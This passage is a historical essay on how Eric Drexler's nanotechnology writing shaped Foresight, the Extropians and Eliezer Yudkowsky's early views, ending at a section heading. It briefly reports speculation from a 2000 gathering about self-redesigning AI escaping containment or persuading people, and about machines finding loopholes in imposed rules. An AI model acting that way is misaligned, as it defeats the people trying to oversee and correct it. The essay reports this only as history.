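# Eric Drexler's influence on Eliezer Yudkowsky and the early AI-risk movement

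## What Engines of Creation said about replicators and thinking machines

Eric Drexler (born 1955) is an American engineer and author. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he argued that machines that build things molecule by molecule and machines that think were both coming, and that either could end human life. Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer who argues that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. He read Drexler when he was young, and the influence still shows in his work. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the companion site to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats living things as nano-scale engineering and uses them as a guide to what a smarter-than-human AI could make.

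Molecular nanotechnology is Drexler's proposed technology for building objects by positioning molecules with precise mechanical control. "Nanotechnology" alone now mostly refers to other work, on materials and very small devices. An assembler is a molecular machine that could build almost any stable structure, including a copy of itself, and a replicator is anything that makes copies of itself. Grey goo is the scenario in which runaway self-copying machines consume the living world. The Singularity, as the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word, is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which prediction fails.

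### Assemblers and the arithmetic of copying

*Engines of Creation* begins with two ways of handling atoms. People make everything from flint axes to silicon chips by moving atoms in bulk, while cells build molecules piece by piece. A ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and adds amino acids to a chain one at a time, and by 1986 genetic engineers could already write the instructions. Chapter 1 extends this in stages. Engineers learn to design proteins that work as machine parts, and protein machines then build tougher machines out of ceramic, metal or diamond. Those machines repeatedly bond reactive molecules to chosen spots on a workpiece. Drexler calls such a machine an assembler, and since an assembler is itself an arrangement of atoms, it can build another one.

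Drexler defends the idea of molecular machines mostly with examples from biology. To the objection that heat would shake them apart, he replies that the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes less than one error in 100 billion operations at ordinary temperatures. This is good evidence that molecular machines can work, but weaker evidence for the particular machines he wanted, because, as he concedes, no cell makes diamond fibre. He argues that this is because evolution proceeds by small changes and could never shut life down to re-equip it. He expected the technology to arrive in ten to fifty years.

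In Chapter 4, Drexler estimates how fast an assembler system could copy itself. He adds up the parts: several arms at about a million atoms each, tape readers and chemical processors, and a simple computer at roughly 100 million atoms. The total is under 150 million atoms, which he rounds up to a billion to leave a margin. He assumes the machine places a million atoms a second, so each copy takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle quote the estimate in their 2004 survey, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

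If only the first machine made copies, it would have 36 of them after ten hours. But the copies make copies too. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which is 36 doublings, and

2^36 = 68,719,476,736

or about 69 billion machines. They would still be easy to overlook. At a billion atoms each, and assuming mostly carbon, the whole crop would weigh between one and two milligrams. On Drexler's figures it would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, if the chemicals held out.

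Drexler acknowledges that the replicators would not keep doubling, because the bottle of chemicals they float in would run dry. His calculation also assumes that every copy has the right molecules within reach and the energy to bond them, and that none breaks down, overheats or runs short because other copies have used the supplies. Outside the bottle, a replicator would have to find its own materials and power, which would require more parts and more time. The figure of 1,000 seconds per copy therefore applies to something like a factory, and is poor evidence of how fast a replicator could spread through a forest.

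The economics, though, depend mainly on the factory, because once machines build copies of themselves, the cost of making one more falls towards the cost of raw material and energy. Drexler imagines a vat of assemblers that grows a rocket engine, and seed-like systems that use sunlight and common materials to turn into almost anything. Self-replication also creates the danger. A faulty replicator, unlike a faulty lathe, passes its fault on to its copies, and someone who wants a billion weapons needs to build only one that can replicate.

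### Machines that design machines

Chapter 5 is about AI. Drexler distinguishes technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. He expects technical AI to cause the larger upheaval, since a machine can design an engine without being able to hold a conversation. One of his examples is EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used to evolve winning fleets for a naval-warfare game. Drexler extrapolates from such programs to automated engineering, in which a computer turns a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help.

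Assemblers would make such systems fast by letting engineers build circuits in three dimensions and to atomic precision. Drexler calculates that even a purely mechanical computer, with parts a few atoms wide and a billion bytes of storage, could fit in a box the size of a bacterium. Its signals would move about 100,000 times slower than the electrical signals in a computer of 1986 but would travel only a millionth as far, so the delay would be about a tenth as long. Electronic versions would be far faster still. In chapter 11 he considers automated engineers that work a million times faster than human ones, which would let them do a year's work in about half a minute.

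In *Engines of Creation*, better design software brings the first assemblers closer, and assemblers then build the computers that run still better design software. Readers later discussed this sort of acceleration using Vinge's word, "Singularity." Drexler, however, mainly describes AI as a tool for engineering, and much of his worry is about who uses it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote the foreword, in which he pictured intelligent machines made from trillions of nanoscopic processors working in parallel. Hans Moravec, a roboticist and AI researcher, reviewed the book for *Technology Review* in October 1986.

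### Accidents, enemies and governments

People remember the book for a passage in chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction". Drexler imagines artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, that crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. He also imagines tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He reports that people in the field already called this the "gray goo problem". Unlike the replicator in chapter 4, these don't need a bottle of chemicals, because the plants live on sunlight and the bacteria on living things. A replicator could displace everything we value without being intelligent or any more interesting than crabgrass.

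Drexler later regretted how this idea was received. In a letter at the front of the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he blamed the popular image of ravenous "nanobots" on a misreading. He wrote that sensibly designed replicators would need specially prepared materials and so would be harmless. Further study had also convinced him that nobody needs tiny self-copying machines, and that desktop-scale factories would be simpler and more efficient. He had described such factories in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, according to the EA Forum's entry *Eric Drexler*. In a 2015 conversation published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he again insisted on distinguishing the capabilities in *Nanosystems* from those in *Engines of Creation*. He is partly right about the misreading, since he did write in 1986 that a careful developer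 could easily make replicators safe. But the popular image also has a basis in the 1986 text, which describes the omnivorous bacteria.

Drexler worried more about deliberate misuse than about accidents. Engineers can design against mistakes, but keeping assemblers out of the wrong hands is, as he puts it, a game against intelligent opponents. He warned that an aggressive state with replicators and AI could seize and rule, or exterminate, even a nation of armed and dedicated freedom fighters.

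Drexler argues that advanced technology would remove some of the protection people have had from their own governments. Even cruel states have needed people as workers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to keep those people alive. In chapter 13 he writes that totalitarian states that needed neither "might well discard most of the population". This could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owners wanted.

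### Why he rejected a ban

Chapter 12 is largely Drexler's answer to why people should not just stop developing technologies this dangerous. He goes through the options in order of severity. Individual researchers can refuse to take part, but others will continue the work. A country or an alliance can outlaw the research, but he thinks this is worse than useless because it leaves the lead to a more repressive state. He allows that unilateral nuclear disarmament makes some sense, since nuclear weapons can destroy a country but cannot occupy or govern it, whereas replicators and AI could do both.

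Drexler takes a verifiable worldwide treaty more seriously, and finds two faults in it. First, negotiators can define a ban on nuclear weapons because these require rare isotopes, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps with no clear place to stop. Each step also brings medical, military or commercial rewards. Second, inspection would be harder than for reactors and missiles, which are large, because dangerous replicators would be microscopic and AI software is intangible. He asks how anyone could ever be sure about "some hacker in a basement". That leaves a ban by force, which would mean conquering nuclear-armed powers and then trusting the conqueror to police the whole world, including itself, forever.

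This is a strong case against a total and permanent ban, but a much weaker one against a slower pace. Drexler does not really extend it that far, since he wants "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold off threats until people are ready for them.

He also rejects the opposite policy, an all-out secret programme, because the Soviet Union would hear of it and might attack while it still could. He thinks a balance of power would fail because, with swift replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He is more open to joint development with the Soviets than one might expect in a book from 1986. Verifying an arms treaty would require each side's experts to live in the other's laboratories, he observes, so they might as well work together. But he argues that two equally armed sides would still endanger each other, so cooperation would not be enough without some new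 kind of defence.

### Buying time and building shields

Drexler's remaining option is to develop these technologies first and carefully. He calls whoever is ahead the "leading force" and hopes it will be the democracies acting together. They need a comfortable lead, because developers who fear losing a race may panic.

Defenders could do some of their preparation early through what Drexler calls design-ahead, which means using known science to design a device in detail before the tools to build it exist. With enough of it, they would have plans ready when the first assembler worked. Anyone else who had done the same would have them too, which is a reason to expect the change to be sudden.

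The first assemblers would also have to be reliable. Drexler proposes giving replicators error-correcting mechanisms and spare copies of their instructions, and having them shut down long before damage could build up into a lasting mutation. They should then be unable to evolve, much as a random change to a computer program usually just makes it fail. The public would get limited assemblers, which make only what their programs specify and copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. These would provide cheap houses and toothbrushes, and remove most of the motive for stealing or reinventing unrestricted assemblers.

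Scientists would still need unrestricted assemblers, so Drexler designs a sealed laboratory for them. It is the size of a thumb and plugs into a computer. The work space at its centre is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors, an explosive charge and a shell of diamond composite surround it. Information can get out, but any attempt to break in sets off the charge and burns the contents. Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit returned to the idea in their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*. Its chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* compares a centimetre of wall around a micron-sized device to a wall kilometres thick around a person. The chapter is on the site of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded but no longer has any connection with.

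The leading force could also destroy its records of how it made the first assemblers. Drexler says all of these measures would only delay others, who would eventually develop assemblers too. He argues that only totalitarian policing of the whole world could prevent this indefinitely, and he calls that "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease".

Drexler's permanent remedy is the active shield, an automated defence that would detect and destroy dangerous replicators, somewhat as white blood cells deal with germs. He would develop shields through competition, with engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems pitting threats against defences in sealed laboratories. The best shields would then be tested in Earth-like environments in space. He admits that nobody can yet describe the threats or the shields. He bases his confidence that shields are possible on analogies with cells that resist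 viruses, bodies that resist bacteria, and police forces that more or less contain criminals. In these cases, defenders fight on home ground, with supplies and allies already in place.

The analogy with immune systems is limited because, as Drexler acknowledges, they often fail, and life survives because there are other bodies, but there is only one biosphere. His better argument is about timing. He says the outcome of an open-ended arms race between equals would be hard to predict, but he expects the leading force to use its temporary military advantage to make sure it has no equals. Shields, backed by the equivalent of a million years of automated engineering, would then face only what someone could put together in secret. Much therefore depends on whether the leading force behaves well. To that end, Drexler asks for checks and balances, public scrutiny and the rule of law, though he grants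 that there are obvious reasons to doubt they will be enough.

Drexler gives AI much less of this attention. While arguing for shields at the end of chapter 11, he adds that if institutions can control institutions, then perhaps "AI systems can control AI systems", but he doesn't develop the idea there.

In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler recalled that he and Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee, had discussed AI safety around 1990, and that Minsky had told him to write the ideas up. Drexler said he had only just done so, in a developed form, after "decades of procrastination on something important." He was recalling conversations from nearly thirty years earlier, and he did not say what either of them had proposed. If his memory is accurate, the ideas went unpublished throughout the 1990s, and readers in that decade knew Drexler's views on the dangers of AI mainly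 from *Engines of Creation*.

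## How Foresight and the Extropians spread the argument, 1986 to 2002

Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* came out. According to the historian W. Patrick McCray in *California Dreamin'*, they first looked for members among people who wanted to settle space. As a student at MIT, Drexler had worked for Gerard O'Neill, the Princeton physicist who designed space colonies, and had helped organise the L5 Society, a group of O'Neill's followers. James Bennett, a space entrepreneur who helped launch Foresight, told McCray that they wanted a non-profit "to deal with the ideas" rather than a mass movement like L5.

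Foresight had useful supporters from early on. In October 1988 the Foresight Institute (1988) listed its advisers as Minsky, the physicist Gerald Feinberg, the magazine publisher Stewart Brand and Arthur Kantrowitz, who wanted "science courts" to settle technical disputes. John Walker, whose company Autodesk made design software, took up Drexler's ideas after reading the book, and Mitch Kapor, a founder of the software company Lotus, was an early donor. Bennett recalled that the typical donor was a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his company went public and gave a few thousand of it. Peterson thought programmers liked nanotechnology because they already controlled bits and loved the idea of controlling atoms too.

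Foresight's first conference, in October 1989, brought together 150 invited chemists, physicists, biologists and computer scientists. According to the Foresight Institute's *1989*, a history of the event, the programme covered the consequences of nanotechnology as well as laboratory work. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who helped invent public-key cryptography, spoke about controlling self-replicating systems, and Kantrowitz argued against classifying the research. From 1993 Foresight gave prizes named after the physicist Richard Feynman for progress towards molecular machines. None of this won over the scientific establishment. McCray quotes a Stanford engineering professor who called Drexler "too far out" in 1991, and the officials who planned the US government's nanotechnology programme in the late 1990s largely ignored him.

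### What people talked about at the gatherings

Foresight Gatherings were weekend meetings for the institute's paying supporters, called Senior Associates. The two gatherings of 1999 were off the record, but Steven Vetter, who ran a small nanotechnology investment firm, described an earlier one in detail in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering* (Vetter, 1994). More than 70 Senior Associates attended that gathering, and Vetter was one of the speakers.

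Drexler's talk was typical of his reasoning. He imagined a robot arm that takes a second to join two parts into something the size of a bread box. Each part is half as big, so a smaller arm can make it from two halves at least as quickly, and so on down to single molecules. A hundred such stages would take roughly 100 seconds and combine 2^100 pieces, or about 10^30, which is more molecules than a bread box holds. Vetter admitted that this simplified a great deal. The argument concerns what physics allows and leaves out how anyone would build the first small arm.

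Drexler also said that anyone relying on nanotechnology should plan on waiting twenty years, and anyone afraid of a competitor should plan on ten. When some listeners recalled similar promises about AI and nuclear fusion, he answered that those fields still had fundamental scientific questions to settle, such as what intelligence is, while nanotechnology needed only engineering. He was wrong, since engineers have built very capable AI without settling what intelligence is, and nobody has built an assembler.

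Bennett spoke about export controls, which he traced back to Iron Age rulers who lamed their smiths to stop them taking the new technology abroad. He thought controls could at most gain time, and that strict ones also slowed the country that imposed them, which made the time gained less valuable. In 1986, Drexler had said much the same about his own delaying measures.

The afternoon session on computer security came closest to later work on AI safety. Mark Miller, who designed operating systems, explained the principle of least authority, which gives a program only the access it needs for its task, so that a fault or a hostile instruction can do limited damage. The group then applied this thinking to containing nanotechnology, rather than AI. Engineers could run a device inside a simulated environment and refuse to release it if it broke out. If AI reached roughly human level, they could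 also use many artificial agents to look for holes in the defences.

### The Extropians

Several regulars at these meetings were also Extropians, a group of mostly libertarian transhumanists led by Max More. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other limits of human biology. The Observer (1995) reported that More had studied at Oxford in the mid-1980s, then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and developed the group's ideas there with Tom Morrow. In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), More defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and other good qualities, and Extropianism as the philosophy of increasing it.

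More founded and edited the magazine *Extropy*, which ran to 17 issues between 1988 and 1996. The Extropy Institute added an e-mail list in 1991, which became the movement's busiest forum. The magazine covered Drexler's subject, nanotechnology, almost from the start. According to Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, the second issue had an item called "Nanotechnology News", a review of Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* and an article co-written by Keith Henson, who had co-founded the L5 Society.

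Drexler also gave the Extropians an account of how cryonics could work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people who have just died in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Californians had been doing this since 1967 without much idea of how to revive anyone. Drexler proposed that molecular machines could repair the frozen tissue, and he gave the idea a chapter in *Engines of Creation*. McCray found "molecular engineering" in the newsletter of the cryonics company Alcor two years before the book, so the idea probably spread first through Drexler's articles. Cryonics mattered personally to More, the first European to sign up with Alcor, and Minsky and Feinberg supported it too. Drexler told the 1994 gathering that cell-repair machines looked very much harder to build than rockets or diamond window panes, which put revival among the most distant applications.

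The Extropians also shared a way of arguing that Drexler called exploratory engineering, the design of things that nobody can build yet. McCray observes that such enthusiasts asked whether a technology was possible, and seldom whether it was needed or would make money. This approach let them take seriously some dangers that most people dismissed as science fiction, but it was a poor guide to which dangers would come first.

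Programmes, magazine contents and conference listings show how far the two circles overlapped:

| Person | With Foresight | With the Extropians |
|---|---|---|
| Ralph Merkle, computer scientist | Regular speaker; helped to revise its safety guidelines | Two articles in *Extropy* |
| Mark Miller, software designer | Spoke in 1994 and 1999 | Speaker at the Extro-5 conference |
| Tom W. Bell, law professor | Spoke in September 1999 on escaping from copyright | Article in *Extropy*, issue 2 |
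| J. Storrs Hall, computer scientist | Sessions on AI ethics and on space in May 2000 | Six articles in *Extropy* |
| Nick Szabo, computer scientist | Session on smart contracts in May 2000 | Four articles in *Extropy*; speaker at Extro-5 |
| Greg Burch, lawyer | Took part in the 1999 guidelines workshop | Banquet speaker at Extro-5 |
| Robin Hanson, economist | Ran economics sessions and helped with a betting market | Wrote on the mailing list |

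The Foresight Institute's *Program 1999 Fall Foresight Weekend* (1999) lists the September 1999 talks, and the Extropy Institute's page for Extro-5 lists that conference's speakers. The people involved also had social ties. Miller and Drexler wrote together about software that works like a market, and Hanson (2000) wrote that parties at Miller's house, where guests covered whiteboards with ideas, influenced his views on how to run a conference.

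It is harder to say whether Minsky and Drexler were extropians. In *a double feature on the extropians*, Tabarrok names both as prominent members, along with Yudkowsky, Hanson and Nick Bostrom, but he was writing in 2023, long after the period. Minsky certainly advised Foresight and spoke at its 1997 gathering. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson lists Minsky and Drexler among the people he invited to an online debate, with More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but an invitation is weak evidence of membership.

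### Betting on the future

Hanson's own contribution was idea futures, a method for settling arguments about the future. People bet on disputed scientific questions, and everyone else can read the odds as the current consensus. Foresight set up such a market at its May 1999 gathering and reopened it a year later (Foresight Institute, *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering*, 2000). Traders bought and sold coupons that paid 100 if a claim came true. Odds of 52 to 55 meant that somebody would pay 52 for a coupon and nobody would sell one for less than 55.

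The claims about AI were new in 2000 and came out of a Friday evening discussion about uploading, which means copying the structure of a particular brain into a computer. One claim was that the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload, and it traded at 52 to 55. The other was that someone would achieve an upload before 2030. Its odds ranged from 20 to 60, a gap so wide that traders had hardly formed a view. Neither claim covered when AI might be built in any other way.

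Participants argued more over nanotechnology. One bettor, sure that somebody would win Foresight's largest prize, the Feynman Grand Prize, by 2015, bought every coupon on offer below 90. Others quickly pushed the price back to between 40 and 50. New money for the whole market was only $1,300 that year, so the odds reflect the hunches of a few enthusiasts. They also show what those enthusiasts thought worth betting on. Slightly more than half the money was on a route to AI that engineers did not take.

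### "Confronting Singularity", May 2000

The best-documented gathering, "Engines of Creation 2000: Confronting Singularity", took place in Palo Alto from 19 to 21 May 2000. Foresight expected 200 people. John Grigg (2000), in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, forwarded the invitation to the Extropian list and hoped that "Eliezer" would report back. The Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000) invited guests to explore "how we can influence the outcome by influencing initial conditions", and disagreed with people who thought that projection was useless beyond the Singularity.

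The organisers wanted work from the guests rather than lectures. Guests would choose among at least a dozen parallel tracks and meet in groups, and each group had to produce something, such as a recommendation, a warning or an unresolved dispute. A volunteer called a "memetic engineer" would write it down, and a central team would pass it to later groups to criticise or extend. The organisers wanted an action plan with dates and commitments by Sunday night.

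Most of the outcomes that Foresight hoped to influence concerned nanotechnology, property and liberty, such as who would get nanotechnology first, who would own the resources of space and whether anyone could prevent nanotech warfare. Controlling AI was not among them, but it did come up in individual sessions. The topics list in the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) includes one that Peter Voss planned, called "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI". He assumed that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 30 years and could redesign itself, including its goals, better than people could. He found it hard to see how anyone could contain or outsmart such a system, whether it acted directly or by persuading people. The best he could suggest was to use philosophy and psychology to ask what values a rational machine would be likely to form.

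Hall, in a session on machine rights, started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws that make robots obey and protect people. He expected very intelligent machines to find loopholes in any rules like these, much as companies hire clever people to get around tax laws. He wanted machines with a real sense of right and wrong, though he admitted that philosophers could not agree on what ethics is. Drexler had treated AI mainly as a tool for engineers, but both men worried about what goals the machine itself would have.

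Four days before the meeting began, the Foresight Institute (2000) published Yudkowsky's notice of his paper *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* on its news site. The paper dealt with a related subject, "seed AI", his term for an AI that starts out less able than a human and improves itself by redesigning itself. The Australian writer Damien Broderick (2000) wrote in *extropian sociality* that he was pleased to have met "Eli, finally" at the event, as well as Burch and Hanson.

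Reports on the Extropian list were mixed. Brian Atkins (2000) enjoyed meeting people but found most of them surprisingly conservative, with very few wanting to speed up the Singularity. He was disappointed that Foresight still concentrated on nanotechnology when there were other routes to the Singularity. Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did not attend. Hanson (2000) warned that his own experience might not be typical because there were so many parallel tracks, and the same caution applies to Atkins's account. Eugene Leitl (2000), replying to Atkins, thought Foresight should now move on to analysing risks and countermeasures, since mainstream science had grasped the basic idea.

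### Bill Joy's essay and the replies

The guests included Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, who appears in the photographs in the Foresight Institute's *Senior Associates at Work and/or Play* (2000). A few weeks earlier, Joy had made the dangers famous with *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a *Wired* essay in which he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans extinct.

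Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it calming, because the future abundance it described made him feel less pressed to solve problems in the present. He spoke at Foresight's 1989 conference, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, a physicist told him that electronics made from single molecules were now practical. He went back to the book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its section on dangers.

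Bill Joy took the threat of grey goo from Drexler, quoting the passage about omnivorous "bacteria" at length. He saw self-replication as the common danger in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because a bomb explodes only once, while a robot or an engineered germ can make more of itself. He also stressed that small groups could build these weapons, since they would require knowledge rather than rare materials or big factories. His fears about intelligent robots came from other sources, chiefly Kurzweil, Moravec and a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

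Joy rejected Drexler's remedy, the active shield, because he thought it might attack the biosphere, as immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect. The only realistic course he saw was relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and give up some kinds of knowledge. He cited the precedent of biological weapons, which the United States had renounced unilaterally before the 1972 treaty.

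Drexler and Joy both thought that someone with little equipment might one day do enormous harm. Drexler concluded that nobody could enforce a ban, but Joy thought the world had to try. Joy admitted that inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, compromising privacy and trade secrets, because companies were developing the same technologies commercially. His plan would therefore be hardest to enforce against small groups with the right knowledge, the threat that frightened him most.

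Merkle pressed this point in an interview that the Foresight Institute quoted on its news site. If 99.99 per cent of developers gave up a technology, he said, the remaining 0.01 per cent would develop it. That follows if a tiny minority can do the work alone, but an incomplete ban could still delay a technology by years if developing it takes a large industry. Joy believed that small groups could do it, so the reply was fair against him. Another reply on the site, apparently by the law professor Glenn Reynolds, used Joy's own precedent to argue that popular agreements to abandon a technology need not have good consequences. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, an engineer who had met Drexler at an L5 Society party in 1978 remarked that some people had become aware of these issues much earlier, possibly because they weren't busy building a successful computer company.

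Foresight's own policy was a set of voluntary rules, the Foresight Guidelines. Drexler, Merkle, Miller, Peterson, Burch, Reynolds and others began them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and Merkle attached a draft to his testimony to Congress that June. The group was still debating whether the guidelines were ready for wide publication when Joy's essay in *Wired* hastened their release. After the essay appeared, Robert Freitas, later Merkle's co-author on *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reviewed them critically, and Merkle and Neil Jacobstein revised them. In its programme for September 1999, Foresight openly said that it wanted to make development safer "without slowing it down", and to do so before someone else wrote rules that it would dislike.

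Merkle also planned a session in May 2000 on technical fixes. One was the broadcast architecture, in which replicators carry no instructions and act only on outside signals, so a stray one can do nothing. He thought that this and similar methods could effectively rule out accidental grey goo but would not stop people who built weapons on purpose. For that he wanted countermeasures ready in advance and some of the analysis kept private. Drexler had also ranked deliberate misuse as the greater danger in 1986.

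### Nick Bostrom

The philosopher Nick Bostrom belonged to the same circle. He was on the guest list for Hanson's debate about the Singularity, and Foresight listed him for the robotics session in May 2000, which Minsky was tentatively due to lead. In 2002 Bostrom published "Existential Risks", a paper about risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential.

In the notes for that session, nanotechnology is a way to reach AI, as it was in *Engines of Creation*. A machine would need hardware, software and a way to sense and act, which cameras and robot arms already provided. Estimates of the computing power needed ranged from Moravec's 10^14 operations per second to 10^17 or more, and nanotechnology would supply far more than that. It would also let scientists measure living brains closely enough to copy the methods of the human cortex into software. The notes do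 not settle whether a self-improving AI would then advance rapidly to superintelligence or run into diminishing returns.

If Bostrom wrote or endorsed these notes, a good deal of his picture of how AI might arrive came from Drexler. The notes don't mention machines with dangerous goals, the subject of Voss's session, so they are weak evidence that Bostrom learned to fear AI from Drexler. The connection between the two men lasted, and Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, lists Drexler's *Radical Abundance* (2013) among its own books.

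## Yudkowsky's reading of Drexler and the plan to build AI before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky joined this circle as a teenager. He was on the Extropian list by November 1996, when he was 17, and by May 2000 he was signing messages as a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute. In accounts spanning more than twenty years, he has named different books as early influences.

### The books he named

Yudkowsky (1998) told the list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he had grown up with a copy of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, science writer Ed Regis's cheerful 1990 survey of extreme technical ambitions. Drexler is one of the book's main figures, along with Moravec and various cryonicists and space colonists, so Yudkowsky could have learned about nanotechnology from it without reading *Engines of Creation*. He recalled wanting to build his own planet, speed up his mind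 and explore the galaxy without dying.

He then borrowed Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library and came to the passage on the Singularity on page 47. He thought Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He published an essay, "Staring Into the Singularity", a few months later and was already recommending it in November 1996, so he must have read Vinge by the age of 17. He credited Vinge, not Drexler, with his choice of career.

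Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that he had lived with the prospect of nanotechnology "since age eleven", that is, since 1990 or 1991, about when Regis's book came out. He also took Drexler as a model, hoping to become "the Drexler of transhuman AI", presumably someone who works out a technology on paper before anyone can build it.

In *Raised in Technophilia*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky named an earlier influence, *A Step Farther Out* by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, which he read at nine. Pournelle was answering people who warned that the Earth was running out of resources. Yudkowsky learned from him to side with scientists and engineers, and came to distrust anyone who said that technology had risks as well as benefits. He assumed that such people wanted either easy applause or a pretext for regulation.

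Yudkowsky made his clearest statement about Drexler's books in 2022, in an online discussion with Drexler. He suggested that somebody write an introduction to nanotechnology for people who had not grown up reading *Engines of Creation* at twelve and *Nanosystems* at twenty. The ages are evidently his own, so he would have read the first book in 1991 or 1992 and the second in 1999 or 2000. If he remembered the ages correctly, he took nanotechnology seriously for years before he read Drexler's technical case for it. One of his readers has claimed that Yudkowsky credited Drexler and Regis with making him a transhumanist, but the reader gave no reference and the claim is unconfirmed.

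*Engines of Creation* has a chapter on how replicators could end human life. Yet Yudkowsky recalled not noticing any threat to the survival of intelligent life until 1997 or 1998, at least five years after he read the book. Joy had a similar experience with it. Pournelle's influence may explain why Yudkowsky, who read it as a boy, remembered mainly the benefits it promised.

### The argument over attack and defence

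In 1996 Yudkowsky still treated nanotechnology as a minor matter. Yudkowsky's *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996) is a letter to someone who had praised the technology in *Fortune* magazine. He replied that far more powerful methods of improving intelligence would come first, and backed this with a short calculation. Computers double in power every 18 months. Once computers do the research, they need 18 months of their own, ever faster, time for each doubling. The first doubling then takes 18 months, the next nine, and so on:

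18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months

Computing power would therefore become infinite three years after machines matched human researchers. He put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of 1996 at 10^12. That gap is about 17 doublings, or 25 years. Adding the last three years gives his date for the Singularity, around 2025. He called the argument "totally implausible", partly because exponential growth does not continue indefinitely. Bacteria in a dish, for example, do not outweigh the world after four days. Drexler had given the same caution about his replicators. The letter contains no hint that nanotechnology might kill anyone.

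Yudkowsky wrote in *Raised in Technophilia* that he changed his mind during a debate about whether nanotechnology would favour attack or defence. Some fellow enthusiasts trusted in unassailable walls of diamond. He answered that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. He added that people could not even secure computer networks, where they can inspect every one and zero.

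The Extropians did argue about this in 1998, though Yudkowsky did not say which debate he meant. That March, Philip Witham (1998), in *spears versus shields*, proposed keeping backup copies of everybody on Earth and in space, so that killing people would achieve little. He granted that no defence had ever worked forever, but pointed out that people had long survived with more than enough power to destroy themselves.

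Yudkowsky's own case is on record from January 1999, slightly later than he remembered. In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that researchers at Foresight or at Zyvex, a company trying to build molecular nanotechnology, would naively publish what they knew and that someone would then reduce the Earth to grey goo. Another member, Billy Brown, objected that the people at Foresight had thought hard about how to prevent this. Yudkowsky replied that active shields, Drexler's automated defences, were "a pipe dream". He argued that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but that replicators built as weapons would win every time.

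His other reasons concerned the incentives for war. He thought nanotechnology would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, easier to develop unseen and better suited to a first strike, and that an attacker would have more to gain. He therefore expected mutual deterrence to fail, and thought nuclear powers that felt threatened might strike first. Brown doubted that a nuclear war would end civilisation. He expected it to set industrial progress back a couple of decades, after which the survivors would still reach the Singularity. Yudkowsky asked whether they would have any better chance the second time, since he expected the means to build nanotechnology to return quickly.

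Three weeks later, in *Nanotech Arms Race*, Yudkowsky (1999) suggested that nanotechnology could make fusion bombs without large amounts of uranium, and that attackers could use these against a shield. Brown (1999), in a reply under the same title, agreed that nanotechnology had "huge destructive potential" but thought cheap robots of many sizes would be more effective than swarms of tiny ones. He also thought there was a limit to how small the bombs could be, because molecular machines rearrange atoms without changing their nuclei and so cannot make matter any better at stopping neutrons. He thought a one-kilogram bomb was possible, but not a one-milligram bomb.

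Brown was right about the neutrons, but a one-kilogram bomb would still be enough to defeat the shields. The more important disagreement was with Drexler, whose shields only had to stop weapons that others could make in secret. Yudkowsky did not show that his uranium-free bomb was practical, but if it were, a secret group might be able to build one too, which would seriously threaten Drexler's plan.

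By June, Yudkowsky had extended the argument from war to ordinary life. In a message on *Indestructable Humans*, he called a free society with nanotechnology "dynamically unstable", because any research lab could make either military goo or a computer far more capable than a person (Yudkowsky, 1999). He expected such a society to end soon in one of two stable states, "death and Singularity". This follows if every lab has unrestricted assemblers, but Drexler had proposed giving the public only limited ones, a possibility Yudkowsky does not discuss in the message.

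### The premises of the plan

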